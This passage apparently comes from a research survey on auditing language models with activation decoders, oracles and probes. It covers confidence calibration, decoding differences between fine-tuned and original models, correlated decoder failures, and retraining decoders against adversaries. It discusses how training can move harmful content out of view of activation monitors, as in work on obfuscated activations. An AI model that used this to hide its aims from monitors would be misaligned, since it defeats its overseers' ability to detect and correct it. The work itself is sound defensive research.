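One of their tests asks for facts about a writer that the subject model can't state reliably, such as the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed these facts better from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. Another test checks whether the descriptions reveal why the model chose an answer. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it chose the marked wrong answer,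 the NLA's description had to show whether the mark was the reason. The researchers knew whether it was because they had also asked the same question without the mark.

The improved NLA outperformed the standard one on most tests, but not at revealing the mark's influence or estimating bloggers' ages. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about either. If so, a better decoder would not help an auditor who wants to know why the model gave its answer.

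When the judge rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague. One that had named a Korean language programme now referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Even the short final phase made the NLA less likely to report concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. The judge gave no credit for claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the reward favoured descriptions of the text.

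After the first 100 steps, training without the judge made the NLA worse at dating old prose and at naming the method behind a mathematical answer, although its reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that information about dates and methods adds little to the reconstruction and is replaced by information that adds more. This could lead to descriptions that mostly repeat the source text. In a variant that read 12 consecutive tokens, descriptions shared runs of 11.2 tokens with the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor that received those 12 tokens of text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

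Denamganaï proposes a different change to the training objective, which would penalize a description whenever a rival account scores nearly as well as the true one. Nobody has tested it yet. Like the factual judge, it needs accounts known to be true, which are easiest to obtain for claims about the text.

An NLA that reads many layers should be harder to fool by moving a concept from one layer to another. Bazzani and Mossing did not test this or any other kind of adversarial pressure.

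### Measuring an oracle's confidence

An auditor can also estimate how far to trust each answer without changing the decoder. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* found that asking oracles to state their confidence as a number gave no useful signal. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

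The most accurate method was to score a list of possible answers. The researchers computed the probability that an oracle would write each of 20 candidate words, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. This raised accuracy from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%, and the most confident half of the answers was right at least 90% of the time. A fixed list excludes generic words such as "secret" or "password", which made up most of the wrong answers in free text and take probability away from the right word.

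This method only works if the auditor can list the possible answers. In a hypothetical example, she offers an oracle two harmless explanations of a model's behaviour, which it would write with probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002. She hasn't thought of "to mislead the grader", which the oracle would write with a probability of 0.03. Rescaling the two listed probabilities to sum to 1 gives the first harmless explanation a confidence of 80%.

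No experiment in the paper applies adversarial pressure, and calibration measured on ordinary cases may not hold under it. When the matched oracles described earlier gave wrong answers, their confidence was often high. An auditor would therefore have to measure calibration again under the pressure she expects.

### Describing the difference between two models

Fine-tuning often introduces the behaviour an auditor is looking for. She can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and decode only the difference:

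Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Subtraction removes much of what both models represent about the text, so text inversion helps a decoder less. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked that NLAs could read activations combined by adding and subtracting those for individual words, as in "king minus man plus woman". At the most informative token, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one.

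The differences were often most revealing at tokens before the user's message. A language model processes those tokens without access to later ones, so someone who controls only the user's message can't change the differences there, although someone who writes the system prompt might be able to disguise them.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained NLAs further on differences from six Taboo models, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On seven new Taboo models, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. For the Qwen models, the decoder also became worse at indicating that there was a secret. Words that suggest concealment, such as "hint", became less common by 9 percentage points on average.

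They also compared methods, with scores from 1 to 5, on three models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. A tool that combines patching and steering averaged 3.55, an activation oracle 3.18 and an NLA without the extra training 2.67. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions typically began with the style and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning in passing, so the agent grading them often missed the misconduct.

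The comparison needs an original model without the behaviour and a decoder that still works on the fine-tuned one. The Qwen NLA worked on lightly fine-tuned models but became unusable on a version trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. No adversary took part in these experiments, so it is unknown whether training could produce a harmful model whose difference from the original looks harmless.

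### When a second decoder adds evidence

None of these remedies is reliable alone, so an auditor may want to combine several. How much this helps depends on whether the decoders fail on the same cases. Suppose that two decoders each miss 25% of harmful cases, and that the auditor investigates whenever either one reports harm. If m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of harmful cases that both miss is

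m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

With independent misses, ρ is 0 and both decoders miss 6.25% of cases. With ρ = 0.6, they both miss 17.5%.

The difference affects what a harmless description is worth. Suppose that one model in ten has a harmful aim and that the decoders never raise false alarms. After one harmless description, the chance that the model has such an aim falls from 10% to 2.7%. A second harmless description lowers it to 0.7% if the misses are independent, but only to 1.9% if ρ is 0.6. (Real decoders do raise false alarms, and acting on either decoder's alarm can nearly double them. A fair comparison between two decoders and one therefore uses the same overall false-alarm rate.)

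A tester can estimate ρ by counting the harmful cases that each decoder misses and the cases that both miss. If each decoder misses 100 of 400 cases, and 70 of those are the same, ρ is 0.6. She needs to repeat the count under adversarial attack, because an adversary who knows about both decoders will look for cases that defeat both.

Decoders built from the same parts are likely to share failures. In the calibration experiments, the oracle and the model it read shared all their weights except for two small adapters. Two such oracles trained on the same questions would share nearly everything, and twenty answers from one oracle would be even less independent. Two NLAs that start from different models can still learn the same harmless name for something harmful if they learn from the same warm-start descriptions.

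A decoder based on another developer's model is now a practical alternative. Zhao and colleagues' inverter based on Qwen3-4B recovered slightly more from Llama 3.1 8B activations than the one based on Llama, with overall scores of 0.624 and 0.608. However, both decode the same activation. If training has moved the harmful content elsewhere, two good decoders will give matching harmless descriptions, both of them accurate for that activation.

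Reading several layers addresses that problem. On six Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA recovered the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. But using one NLA on several layers repeats any systematic error it makes, and an NLA that combines all the layers produces only one description, so the auditor has no others to compare it with.

A probe is a more independent check because it doesn't write text, so habits of wording can't affect its result. But someone has to choose what the probe looks for, and the content has to be easy to find. In the template stories from *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes flagged a claim only when their prediction contradicted it with over 90% confidence. On models trained without RECAP, every flag was correct, but the probes caught only 27 of 733 false claims about content that the activations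 could have held. When a probe doesn't flag a claim, the auditor should therefore check whether the probe could have detected the content.

### Retraining on the cases that fooled a decoder

When a test reveals cases that fool a decoder, its developers can add those cases to the training data with the correct answers. The answers matter as much as the activations. In Bersia and Gaintseva's study, the matched oracles developed a blind spot for the secret word after they had been exposed to it in training without having to report it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave their NLAs extra training that rewarded naming the secret, and the NLAs improved even on words outside the training set. The two methods differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but developers who retrain a decoder should at least include questions about the hidden trait. They also need to include models without the trait,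 or the decoder may learn to report it everywhere.

A retrained decoder will probably do well on the cases it was just trained on, so the tester has to measure its flip rate on new ones and should also let the adversary adapt to the new version. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that an adversary who could respond to each retraining still succeeded against simpler activation monitors after more than 70 rounds.

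Later work suggests that the outcome depends largely on whether the model or the monitor is trained last. When Fel and colleagues trained new probes after the subject model's training had finished, the probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* cites a similar result from 2025, for fine-tuning that took the old probe into account. An auditor is therefore better placed if she trains a new decoder after the developer has finished and keeps it private. If the developer sees the results and trains the model again, the developer regains the advantage. Retraining the monitor while the subject model is still learning can backfire, as it did in Fel and colleagues' small network.

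Oracles are quick to train, so an auditor could train a private one for each audit. But no published study appears to have tested a natural-language decoder over repeated rounds of attack and retraining, so nobody knows how long the advantage of keeping an oracle private would last.
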